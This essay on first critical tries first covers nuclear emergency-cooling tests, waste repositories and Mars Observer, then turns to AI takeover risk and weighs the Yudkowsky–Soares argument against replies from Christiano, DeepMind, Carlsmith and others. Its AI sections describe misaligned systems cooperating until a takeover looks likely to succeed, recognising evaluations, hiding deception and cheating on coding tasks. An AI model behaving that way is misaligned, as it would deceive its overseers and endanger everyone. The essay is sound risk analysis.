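Only three of the eight possible combinations are disastrous, and in all three people are relying on the component. Dalrymple expected that his plan, if it failed, would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. He was predicting that people would notice the failure before they relied on the system. Planners cannot always make a fault visible or a step reversible, but they usually have some control over when people start relying on a component.

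### Emergency cooling in American reactors

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the products of the chain reaction are still decaying. This heat is a small percentage of the reactor's normal output, but it can melt the fuel if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. An emergency core cooling system is meant to prevent this by quickly sending more water into the core.

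Early American power reactors were small, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was confident that their containment buildings would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. But the plants soon grew, as *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes. In 1963 General Electric sold a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, expecting to lose money on it. Before that plant began operating in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger ones, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. For much of this time, the industry had operating experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less.

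In October 1967 an AEC task force reported that a meltdown was improbable, but that it could breach the containment building if emergency cooling failed. The whole industry therefore depended on the assumption that emergency cooling would work, although nobody had tested it on anything like a large reactor. The AEC relied instead on calculations, cautious assumptions and engineering judgement.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), work began in 1963 on the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in the Idaho desert. Engineers planned to try out the emergency equipment in non-nuclear experiments, then break an 18-inch coolant pipe, withhold the emergency water and study the melting core. They expected to break the pipe in the winter of 1968.

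Delays began almost immediately. Commercial designers switched to fuel clad in zircaloy, a zirconium alloy, so in 1965 the LOFT engineers had to change their own fuel and redo the safety studies. Some AEC staff doubted that a small reactor would provide useful evidence about large ones. Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the AEC, also worried about quality. Another Idaho reactor had lost a year after excess pressure ruined a pipe, and workers had then installed its control drives backwards. Shaw stopped LOFT when it was about 10 per cent complete. He set such high standards that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps, and construction halted altogether from May 1968 to October 1970.

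Shaw's argument was reasonable, since a test with unreliable parts might have produced results that nobody could repeat. But the AEC also diverted money from LOFT to breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, and it kept licensing large plants while the test made no progress. Shaw eventually changed LOFT's purpose from melting a core to finding out whether emergency cooling could prevent melting, and whether the computer programs that regulators used could predict the result.

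The first bad news came from Semiscale, a much smaller experiment that the Idaho engineers had built to help design LOFT. It was an electrically heated model reactor with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Between November 1970 and March 1971, the engineers let its cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

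Semiscale differed from a power reactor in many ways besides its size, so this did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But the engineers had not expected the result, which was a good reason to doubt the calculations behind the licences.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing it to license plants faster, and it feared a public debate. In June 1971 it published interim criteria, which took effect without the usual comment period. These amounted to limits on how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. When news of the tests came out, critics called for the 11 plants then operating to shut down.

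Public hearings opened in January 1972 and took up 135 days over the next year and a half. They produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and revealed divisions among the AEC's own experts. In December 1973 the AEC announced its final rule, which Walker and Wellock describe as a small but important revision of the interim criteria. Even so, some designers had to change their fuel significantly, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for the upgrades, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *No Undue Risk*. The controversy also helped persuade Congress to break up the AEC in 1974 and give regulation to a separate agency, the NRC.

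This was a late failure because people were already relying on plants whose safety calculations had become doubtful. It was expensive rather than disastrous because the Semiscale tests exposed the problem before a large pipe broke, and because utilities could reduce power and modify their plants. The AEC's secrecy put some of this protection at risk, since a warning is useful only if it reaches people who are free to act on it.

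### What LOFT found in the end

LOFT's first nuclear test took place in December 1978, ten years later than planned. Engineers simulated a complete break in a large pipe. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, the computer model predicted that the fuel could reach 1,350°F (about 730°C) and that water would return within 90 seconds. In the test, the fuel reached only about 1,000°F (540°C), and the water returned within 44 seconds.

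Critics were unimpressed by LOFT, which had less than 2 per cent of the output of a typical plant. Robert Pollard of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Time that using it was like testing a moon rocket with a kite.

That was unfair to the experiment, but its size did matter. By 1981 engineers had run three large-break tests with nuclear heating, and the fuel's metal cladding stayed much cooler than in the licensing calculations. The OECD LOFT Project (1990), an international programme that later took over the reactor, attributed part of this margin to water rewetting the fuel early, which seemed likely to help much less in a full-size core. In 1984 the project ran another large-break test, proposed by Britain, under conditions chosen to minimise rewetting. The early tests were therefore good evidence that the calculations were cautious about large breaks, but weaker evidence of how large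 the margin was in a commercial plant.

They also did not help predict the next accident. On 28 March 1979, less than four months after the first test, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted, although the containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe. After the accident, LOFT's engineers turned to small breaks and other slow accidents, and ran another 25 tests.

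Further faults appeared later. For example, the NRC found that loose pipe insulation could clog the screens of the sumps that collect water after a leak. Changes in fuel have also raised new questions. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* finds that tests on fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor may not apply to every loss-of-coolant accident, partly because researchers heated it at a standard rate taken from early studies. According to World Nuclear News' *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability*, Idaho National Laboratory can now investigate such questions with real fuel again, which the United States had been unable to do since an earlier reactor there closed.

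The good result in 1978 does not show that the AEC was right to license so many plants first, because a fair judgement of that decision must also consider what would have happened if the test had gone badly. If there had been a one in five chance that emergency cooling was inadequate, the late test would still have gone well four times out of five, and the decision would have looked wise. In the fifth case, the NRC would have had to shut down or restrict dozens of large plants, or let them run with a known fault.

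The AEC's best defence is that waiting would also have done harm. Utilities faced power shortages, and their main alternative was coal, which was polluting the air. The AEC could also order improvements to plants already running, and often did. By 1976 regulators had required 64 safety upgrades at a single reactor in California. This is a fair defence of licensing some plants before the test, but not of letting the test slip for a decade while the number of plants grew. The AEC could have protected LOFT's budget, or issued fewer permits until the results came in. It could probably also have run the Semiscale tests years earlier, since they needed no nuclear fuel.

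### Demonstration before approval

US rules now require more evidence in advance for unfamiliar designs. Section 50.43(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*) applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that use innovative means to achieve safety. An applicant must demonstrate how each safety feature performs, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these, and show that the features affect each other only in acceptable ways. It must also have enough data to check the analytical tools used in its safety case, across normal operation and specified accidents. The applicant can instead test a prototype plant, in which case the NRC may impose extra conditions to protect the public during the tests.

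The requirement for data is the most important one in a case like emergency cooling. In 1970 the designers had plenty of analysis but lacked the measurements to show whether it was right, so a rule that accepted analysis alone would have allowed them to proceed.

However, the rule covers operating licences, not construction permits. A company that applies for the two separately can start building before it has met the requirement, and will then have an almost finished plant to defend. A combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, avoids this problem. A newer set of rules, which includes the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements*, also calls for a demonstration of each required safety feature, and extends it to the conditions the feature will face throughout the plant's life.

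### Adaptive staging

In *One Step at a Time* (2003), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, proposed "adaptive staging" for nuclear waste repositories. This approach is more flexible than linear staging, in which planners choose a single path to a fixed end point, use each stage mainly to review costs and schedules, and change the path only if compelling evidence forces them to.

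In adaptive staging, planners start with a provisional plan and expect to change it. Between stages they hold a formal review, which the committee calls a Decision Point. They gather what they have learned, work out options for the next stage (including returning to an earlier one), and reassess the safety of the whole repository. They then publish their findings and discuss them with the people affected before deciding what to do.

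The committee mainly wanted these reviews to stop a series of small decisions, each made on narrow grounds, from leading a programme onto an unsound path. Something like this happened with emergency cooling. The AEC came to rely on an untested system for the safety of dozens of large reactors by approving the reactors one at a time, rather than through a single decision. Each new application looked much like the last.

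For Yucca Mountain, the committee recommended a pilot stage. Workers would first place simulated, non-radioactive waste in one section of the repository, and later a small fraction of the real waste. The Department of Energy would show that it could retrieve the waste, and would build enough surface storage that workers would not have to put waste underground as fast as it arrived. It would still have to analyse the safety of the full repository from the start, which is sensible because a small pilot could be safe even if the complete design was not.

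The National Research Council offered twelve questions to help planners choose between adaptive staging and a linear plan. Adaptive staging suits unprecedented, controversial projects whose effects appear slowly and that face no immediate emergency. The committee tried the questions on two space programmes. Apollo met only two of the twelve criteria for adaptive staging and succeeded with a linear plan. The International Space Station met seven, and its linear plan went badly, with the cost rising from a promised $8 billion to more than $40 billion.

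This comparison is less convincing than it looks. The committee scored Apollo as having no significant technical uncertainty and no high risks, although three astronauts had died in a fire on the ground and von Braun had not thought the first Saturn V flight could succeed. Such answers are easy to give once a programme has worked, but planners have to answer the questions at the beginning.

There are also objections to adaptive staging itself, several of them from the committee, which acknowledged that the method was untried. Monitoring, research and the ability to reverse a step all cost money early on, while the mistakes they prevent are hypothetical. Reviews may slow the work even if they run alongside it. Opponents could also deny a project the money it needs to keep its steps reversible, then attack it for making errors it can't undo. The committee accepted that a fixed plan under central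 command may be better in an emergency, because doing nothing could be worse than doing the wrong thing.

### Onkalo

Finland's Onkalo repository is a useful test of these ideas, although its developers did not set out to follow the American committee. It lies more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock of Olkiluoto, an island on the west coast. Posiva, which built it, plans to seal spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay and close the tunnels in about a hundred years.

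Much of Finland's programme for disposing of spent nuclear fuel has been adaptive. Investigators studied several sites before Posiva proposed Olkiluoto in 1999, and the local municipality could veto the choice. The National Research Council cited Finland as one of the few countries where stakeholders had taken part in selecting a site. Posiva began excavating Onkalo in 2004 to study the rock, and in 2015 it received a licence to build the repository. It then had to apply separately for permission to operate. In August 2024, before it had that permission, it started a trial run with canisters containing no spent fuel.

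In other respects, Onkalo followed a linear plan. In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for disposal to begin in 2020, and Posiva kept to one basic design from Sweden. The programme missed the 2020 date but still got much further than Yucca Mountain. Its progress is therefore better evidence for separate licences, local consent and early work underground than for the full method the committee proposed.

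The trial run resembles the first part of the committee's pilot stage. It can show whether machines can seal the canisters, carry them down and put them in place. If something goes wrong, workers can take the canisters out again, and nobody is yet relying on them to contain anything dangerous.

But the trial cannot show that copper will survive underground for 100,000 years. In 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve a repository of the same design until the developer had resolved doubts about corrosion. The government approved it in 2022. If the canisters corroded too quickly after closure, people might not notice for a very long time, and by then the waste would be extremely hard to retrieve. Staging cannot remove this risk, so the decision to close Onkalo will have to rest on corrosion experiments and on indirect evidence, such as natural copper that has survived in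 rock for millions of years.

Posiva can continue that research while the tunnels are open, but the option to remove canisters will become less useful as the tunnels fill. If removing a canister takes as long as installing it, undoing 80 years' work would take another 80 years. The research is therefore most valuable in the first few decades, while there are still few enough canisters to take out.

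## When the decisive step cannot be rehearsed

A first critical try is the first use of a system in conditions where nobody can undo a failure. The final closure of Onkalo will nearly be one, but copper corrodes the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so earlier tests can help predict how it will corrode after closure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think humanity faces a much harder first critical try when AI first becomes able to take over the world.

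Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He and Soares set it out again in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In May 2026 he defended it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The argument has three premises.

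1. People can safely test only AI systems that could not take over if they tried. The first system that could take over will see an option that the tested ones did not have.
2. Developers must make that system safe with methods they have proven only on weaker ones, so the methods have to carry over.
3. If the methods fail, the AI kills or disempowers everyone, and nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

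Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. His good behaviour in a trial as mock dictator of a town would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople would be watching him and could still refuse him the real job.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather plenty of information from weaker AI systems, but he doesn't expect it to be enough. The argument doesn't depend on AI becoming powerful overnight, although he has also predicted sharp gains in ability.

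### How different the decisive conditions will be

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that requires a sudden transfer from weak systems to very intelligent ones, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent.

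Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on a similar idea, which it calls approximate continuity. The plan assumes that AI's general abilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort used to develop it. If so, tests of today's models give some warning about the next ones, and developers can prepare safeguards with a reasonable margin. The plan can tolerate jumps that are small, rare and narrow enough. For example, a model that suddenly excels at one task will probably still lack other abilities it would need to cause a disaster.

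DeepMind offers four pieces of evidence against large jumps in AI capability. Such jumps are rare in other technologies that many people are working to improve. Average scores over many tasks have followed computing power fairly closely, and in one study the company cites, researchers predicted them to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computation. Single tasks are less predictable, but DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step, and the two it describes both involved roughly a tenfold increase in computation or more. Finally, it considers most specific arguments for future jumps weak. The one it takes most seriously is that many abilities might appear together once a model can reason coherently enough.

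An error of 20 points is large if a safeguard depends on the forecast. DeepMind also acknowledges that someone outside a company might find a way to make a model already in use much more capable, giving its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

Steady growth in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 50 and a failed attempt at zero. It will cooperate as long as an attempt has less than a 50 per cent chance of success. If four successive versions have chances of 20, 35, 48 and 53 per cent, their ability grows smoothly, but only the last one rebels. Tests of the first three would show only cooperation.

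Yudkowsky makes a related point about the fall of France in 1940. French commanders expected the German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans crossed continuously, one battalion after another, but France had no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

DeepMind's assumption doesn't guarantee that time either. The company accepts that automated AI research could cause a large jump in a short calendar time, and hopes that AI will speed up safety work too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, finds that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested. But growth could still be faster than exponential, and much depends on how long each cycle of AI improving AI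 research takes. DeepMind has good reasons to expect some warning of dangerous abilities, but much less reason to expect that a well-behaved model will stay well behaved when its options change.

### How much will carry over

Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much people can learn before the decisive step. He argues that researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures and measure their progress in understanding models against standards they can't yet meet. They can also study deception before any model is good enough at it to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that a model that hides its aims will also hide many other problems until it is too late. Christiano answered that developers who don't solve deception will fail anyway, and those who do can then study the other problems.

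He concedes that no plan he knew of was likely to work without a lot of revision, and that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the obvious experiments would not settle how an AI would act if it could really seize power. Researchers could make a weaker AI believe it had that chance, for example with a fake weapon, and train it not to seize power. But an AI that falls for a fake weapon is a different system from one that can build a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers could instead examine an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more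 capable, and nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared the problem to spaceflight. He imagined a capsule whose software has a setting that is always 1 during tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other calculations, and the engineers can't read the code.

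*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to the book, proposes replacing the leap with many small steps, so that no generation of AI has to align a system vastly more intelligent than itself. Developers would first train AI agents to follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert about 12 months and that people can still check. They would then ask these agents to build a successor that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks, and so on. Many 12-month agents could jointly grade one 24-month agent, or test it on questions to which only they had the answers.

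The book repeats Yudkowsky's objection that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. The reply's writer thinks agents that can do a year's research would be enough, and asks why they would stop following instructions on tasks like those they were trained on. A critic in the comments answered that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where software can check for cheating. Alignment research has no comparable check.

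The risks of small steps also add up. Suppose a single leap would fail half the time. If failures are independent, ten smaller steps are safer only if each one fails less than 6.7 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one failure is still 40 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is about 10 per cent. The proposal therefore depends on each step having much less than a tenth of the leap's chance of failure, which is plausible only if people or trustworthy AI systems find and repair faults between steps.

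Sam Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers who commented on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, called the dispute a matter of degree. Both accept that there will be critical tries. Marks thinks work on weaker systems can reduce the risk substantially, and says Yudkowsky doesn't often engage with the most plausible reasons for thinking so. They are right that the essay doesn't settle the matter. Its historical examples show that careful people can learn too little from earlier attempts, but the examples can't show how much of what is learned from weaker AI systems will carry over to stronger ones.

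### Which failures would be final

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith asked which tries are critical and when. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try for the drinker, since the water might contain a deadly poison. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely and people can't learn enough in safer settings to make it unlikely.

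For AI, he looks for the point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could become possible.

| What would be enough for a takeover | Carlsmith's view of the chances of preventing it |
|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | People can prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to every agent |
| Several agents working together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others; keeping agents from coordinating would help |
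| Several agents seeking power separately within a short period | Harder still, because it can happen without any coordination |
| Several agents seeking power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-period case, because people have time to notice and respond |

If no agent could ever take over alone, people could survive an individual misaligned AI and learn from it. Yudkowsky replies that a system of AIs policing one another is also untested, and that nobody gets a second attempt if it fails. Carlsmith similarly thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of agents will probably become able to take over together. Spreading power among many systems could therefore delay the critical try and make it less likely to go wrong, since more agents would have to misbehave at once. But those agents may share training methods and so have the same faults.

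### Mars Observer

One of Yudkowsky's main examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In Yudkowsky's account, vapours leaked slowly during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, a thorough knowledge of the physics and years to prepare, but he argues that tests on Earth could not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

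NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) puts the failure earlier, while the probe was pressurising its fuel tanks. Controllers had programmed the probe to switch off its transmitter for ten minutes, to protect the transmitter from the shock of the explosive charges that opened the valves. They never heard from the probe again. Without data or wreckage, the board could not prove any of the roughly 60 explanations it considered. It thought the most probable was that nitrogen tetroxide, which ignites on contact with the fuel, had seeped back through the check valves and condensed in cold pipes. Pressurising the tanks would have pushed it into the fuel line. If the line burst, escaping helium would have set the probe spinning.

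The valves had a good record in Earth orbit, and engineers accepted them for Mars "by similarity". The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). In February 1992, managers postponed this until the probe reached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused trouble on other spacecraft. Valves meant to hold for five days near Earth now had to hold for eleven months in much colder conditions. The decision probably looked harmless, since the team expected to need no major manoeuvre on the way (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

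After the loss, engineers tested identical valves on the ground for a few hundred hours at most. The results implied that one or two grams of nitrogen tetroxide could have leaked during the voyage even if every valve was working normally, and NASA's board considered a few tenths of a gram a serious concern. Nobody could have rehearsed the whole voyage, but a fairly short test would have revealed the leakage if somebody had asked how the new plan changed what the valves had to do. The Ariane 5 engineers missed a feasible test in a similar way. Later experiments on how the two liquids mixed gave less clear results because most produced no surge in pressure and none could reproduce zero gravity.

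Mars Observer is therefore good evidence that a capable organisation can fail at something new, but weaker evidence that tests could not have helped. The failure ended the mission, but NASA still had a list of faults to correct before it flew a similar spacecraft. An AI takeover would leave nobody able to use such a list.

### First attempts that worked

Carlsmith's example of success on the first try is the Moon landing. People prepared for it in safer conditions that were similar enough for them to learn what they needed. By July 1969 astronauts had flown the rocket and both spacecraft. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had taken a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Apollo 11 still had to complete the descent, land and take off again, but crews had done much of the rest before.

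Viking 1 landed on Mars on its first attempt in 1976. The lander stayed attached to its orbiter while the team studied photographs of the planned site, and they postponed the landing by 16 days because the site looked too rough. The lander then worked for six years. Yudkowsky describes how it was lost. Engineers could correct mistakes after launch by sending Viking new software from Earth, but this correction mechanism could fail like any other component. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the update that would have repaired the damage.

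SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* describes two missions from 1998. Mars Climate Orbiter flew into the Martian atmosphere because of a navigation error. Deep Space 1 succeeded, proving ion propulsion and onboard autonomous operation in space so later missions could rely on them. It was a technology mission, so a failed engine would have been a useful if expensive result.

NASA ran all of these missions, so general professionalism does not explain the difference. Apollo 11's crew had met most of the new conditions beforehand, and Viking's controllers could inspect landing sites from orbit before committing to a landing. Mars Observer's managers changed an important condition without retesting the parts it affected, and the probe's transmitter was off during one of its riskiest operations. The board thought that a slower sequence, with the transmitter on, might have let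 controllers detect and correct a problem. A few well-known missions can't establish how often such measures work.

### What planners can do

If Yudkowsky and Soares are even partly right, planners should first try to make the decisive conditions less new. Kokotajlo points out that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was a first try in a strong sense, but the eleventh flight of an identical capsule is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts. AI developers can move towards the second case by making tests as close as possible to real use and harder for models to recognise. They could also change less from one model to the next. Kokotajlo complains that developers do basic tests of many improvements and then combine them all in a new model.

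When planners can't test a step, they have to rely on theory, but even a strong theory can fail in new conditions. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that nuclear physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. *A Closer Look at Before and After* makes the same point with Newton's mechanics, which made a great many correct predictions but fails close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A planner should therefore ask whether a theory has already predicted surprising results in unfamiliar conditions, and should take its small failures seriously. No current theory of AI behaviour is nearly as reliable as nuclear physics or Newton's mechanics.

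The step can also be made less critical. Kokotajlo suggests layers of monitoring, redundancy, and rewards for AI systems that cooperate, so that one misaligned system would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Giving AI fewer powers at first and keeping each extension reversible would have a similar effect. These measures work only if people act on the problems they reveal. One commenter put much of his hope in catching problems by examining models' internal workings. Another replied that the company would continue anyway, because its rivals would otherwise catch up.

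Yudkowsky and Soares favour the remaining option, which is not to take the step. Kokotajlo's rough estimates show how a moderate risk can grow into a case for stopping. He would give a single critical try about a two-in-three chance of success if ordinary overoptimism were the only other problem. If two independent tries with those odds both had to succeed, the chance of failure would be 56 per cent. After allowing for poor understanding, secrecy and above all competition, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies race ahead on their current plans. These figures are judgements that depend heavily on how many critical tries there are and whether success at one makes the next safer.

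### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with strong predictive theories sometimes succeed the first time, so evidence of such a theory should shift their view. Researchers might provide it by correctly predicting, several times in a row, how each new generation of models will behave when it gains an option that earlier ones lacked, including when the prediction is surprising. A long record of good behaviour alone would not be enough. Judging by their example of Mercury, even excellent predictions with a few unexplained exceptions might not satisfy them. This makes their position very hard to refute before the decisive step, though any view that treats that step as fundamentally different will have the same problem.

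Their critics should become more worried if a safety method works for several generations and then fails suddenly when models acquire a new ability. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* already allows that agents capable of year-long research might scheme by default, and clear cases of this would undermine the plan for small steps. DeepMind would have to rethink its approach if models made large, frequent jumps across many abilities at once, or if a fundamentally different way of building AI emerged.

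Researchers can begin to measure what Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about by applying a safety method developed on older models, unchanged, to each newer generation and recording how much of its benefit remains. A steady decline would support Yudkowsky's pessimism, while a benefit that persists would support Marks's optimism. The test should include deliberately misaligned models that can recognise when they are being evaluated.

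## How long to wait for proof

Waiting for better evidence is risky when other dangers continue in the meantime. That was the argument for fielding the first GMD interceptors largely untested. How long to wait depends mainly on how fast research improves the unproven part and how serious the outside danger is.

Suppose a village lies below a mountain lake held back by a bank of loose rock. Engineers have a new method for draining the lake, but they can try it only once, because a failed attempt would break the bank and flood the village. The method has a 0.6 chance of working now. After t months of research the chance would be

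1 − 0.4e^(−t/12),

so the chance of failure halves about every eight months. Meanwhile there is a 0.5 per cent chance each month that the bank will collapse by itself. The village is safe only if the bank holds until the attempt and the attempt then works, which has a chance of

e^(−0.005t) × (1 − 0.4e^(−t/12)).

The best wait is about 23 months. By then the method has a 0.94 chance of working and there is a 0.89 chance that the bank has held, so the chance of both is 0.84. At that point, another month of research would raise the method's chance of working by 0.5 per cent of its current value, which only just offsets the risk of the bank failing during that month.

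| Outside danger per month | Time for research to halve the chance of failure | Best wait | Chance that the village is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 months | 23 months | 0.84 |
| 2% | 8 months | 9 months | 0.68 |
| 6% | 8 months | None | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 2 months | 10 months | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 33 months | 35 months | 0.68 |
| 0.5% | 67 months | 20 months | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | Research achieves nothing | None | 0.60 |

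The exact length of the wait matters little. In the original case, waiting one year gives 0.80 and waiting three gives 0.82. The speed of research matters much more. The best wait is short if research is very fast, because the engineers soon know enough. It is also short if research is very slow, because they gain little by waiting, and it is zero if research achieves nothing.

Damon Binder applied the same balance to advanced AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept an even higher risk.

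### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Although the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote some of the founding work on the danger of human extinction, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for haste. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

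His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He gives people an average of 40 more years without it. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Most of this result comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

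Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, as in the lake example. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Discounting future years makes waiting more attractive, because the long life after a successful launch counts for less. Assuming that life would also be much better after a launch usually makes waiting less attractive. For many settings, he favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

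The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers little besides their own well-being, although many people also care about future generations. He thinks most people would refuse even a small risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a thousand-year life. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

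Bostrom warned readers that his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out important factors, including the view that counts all possible future people. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic still expected people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's narrower view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

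That is a fair defence of the exercise, and the deaths caused by delay should count for something. But an average doesn't show how much risk people would be taking. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of dying at once also average 42 years, and few people would swap an ordinary life for that.

The choice of whom to count also changes which outside danger to include in the calculation. For people alive today, it is their own death, at roughly 2.5 per cent a year on Bostrom's figures. For humanity as a whole, it is extinction from other causes, which might be 0.1 per cent a year. If we apply the lake formula to AI and assume that research halves the chance of failure every eight years, the best wait is about seven years with the first figure and 41 with the second. Much of the dispute between Bostrom and Häggström is therefore about ethics, and better forecasts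 of AI would not settle it.

### Gan on ceilings and deadlines

The engineers at the lake know how quickly their research improves the method, but nobody knows how quickly AI safety research improves its methods. The economist Li Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* what a regulator can promise the public without knowing that rate.

Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and, at full speed, takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task.

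There are two sources of danger. Running a dangerous model adds risk every month. Moving to a stronger model adds risk according to how far the laboratory moves, however fast it goes. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same factor:

monthly hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Slowing down without learning anything doesn't change the total risk from progress, but it adds months of exposure to the models already running.

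The regulator wants to promise that the hazard will not exceed about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

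Whether this is as comfortable as it looks depends on how productive safety research is. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the 5.8 halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. For any rule to work, the research must be at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. The real minimum is higher, because that figure assumes the laboratory spends everything on safety, which would leave it nothing with which to build the final model.

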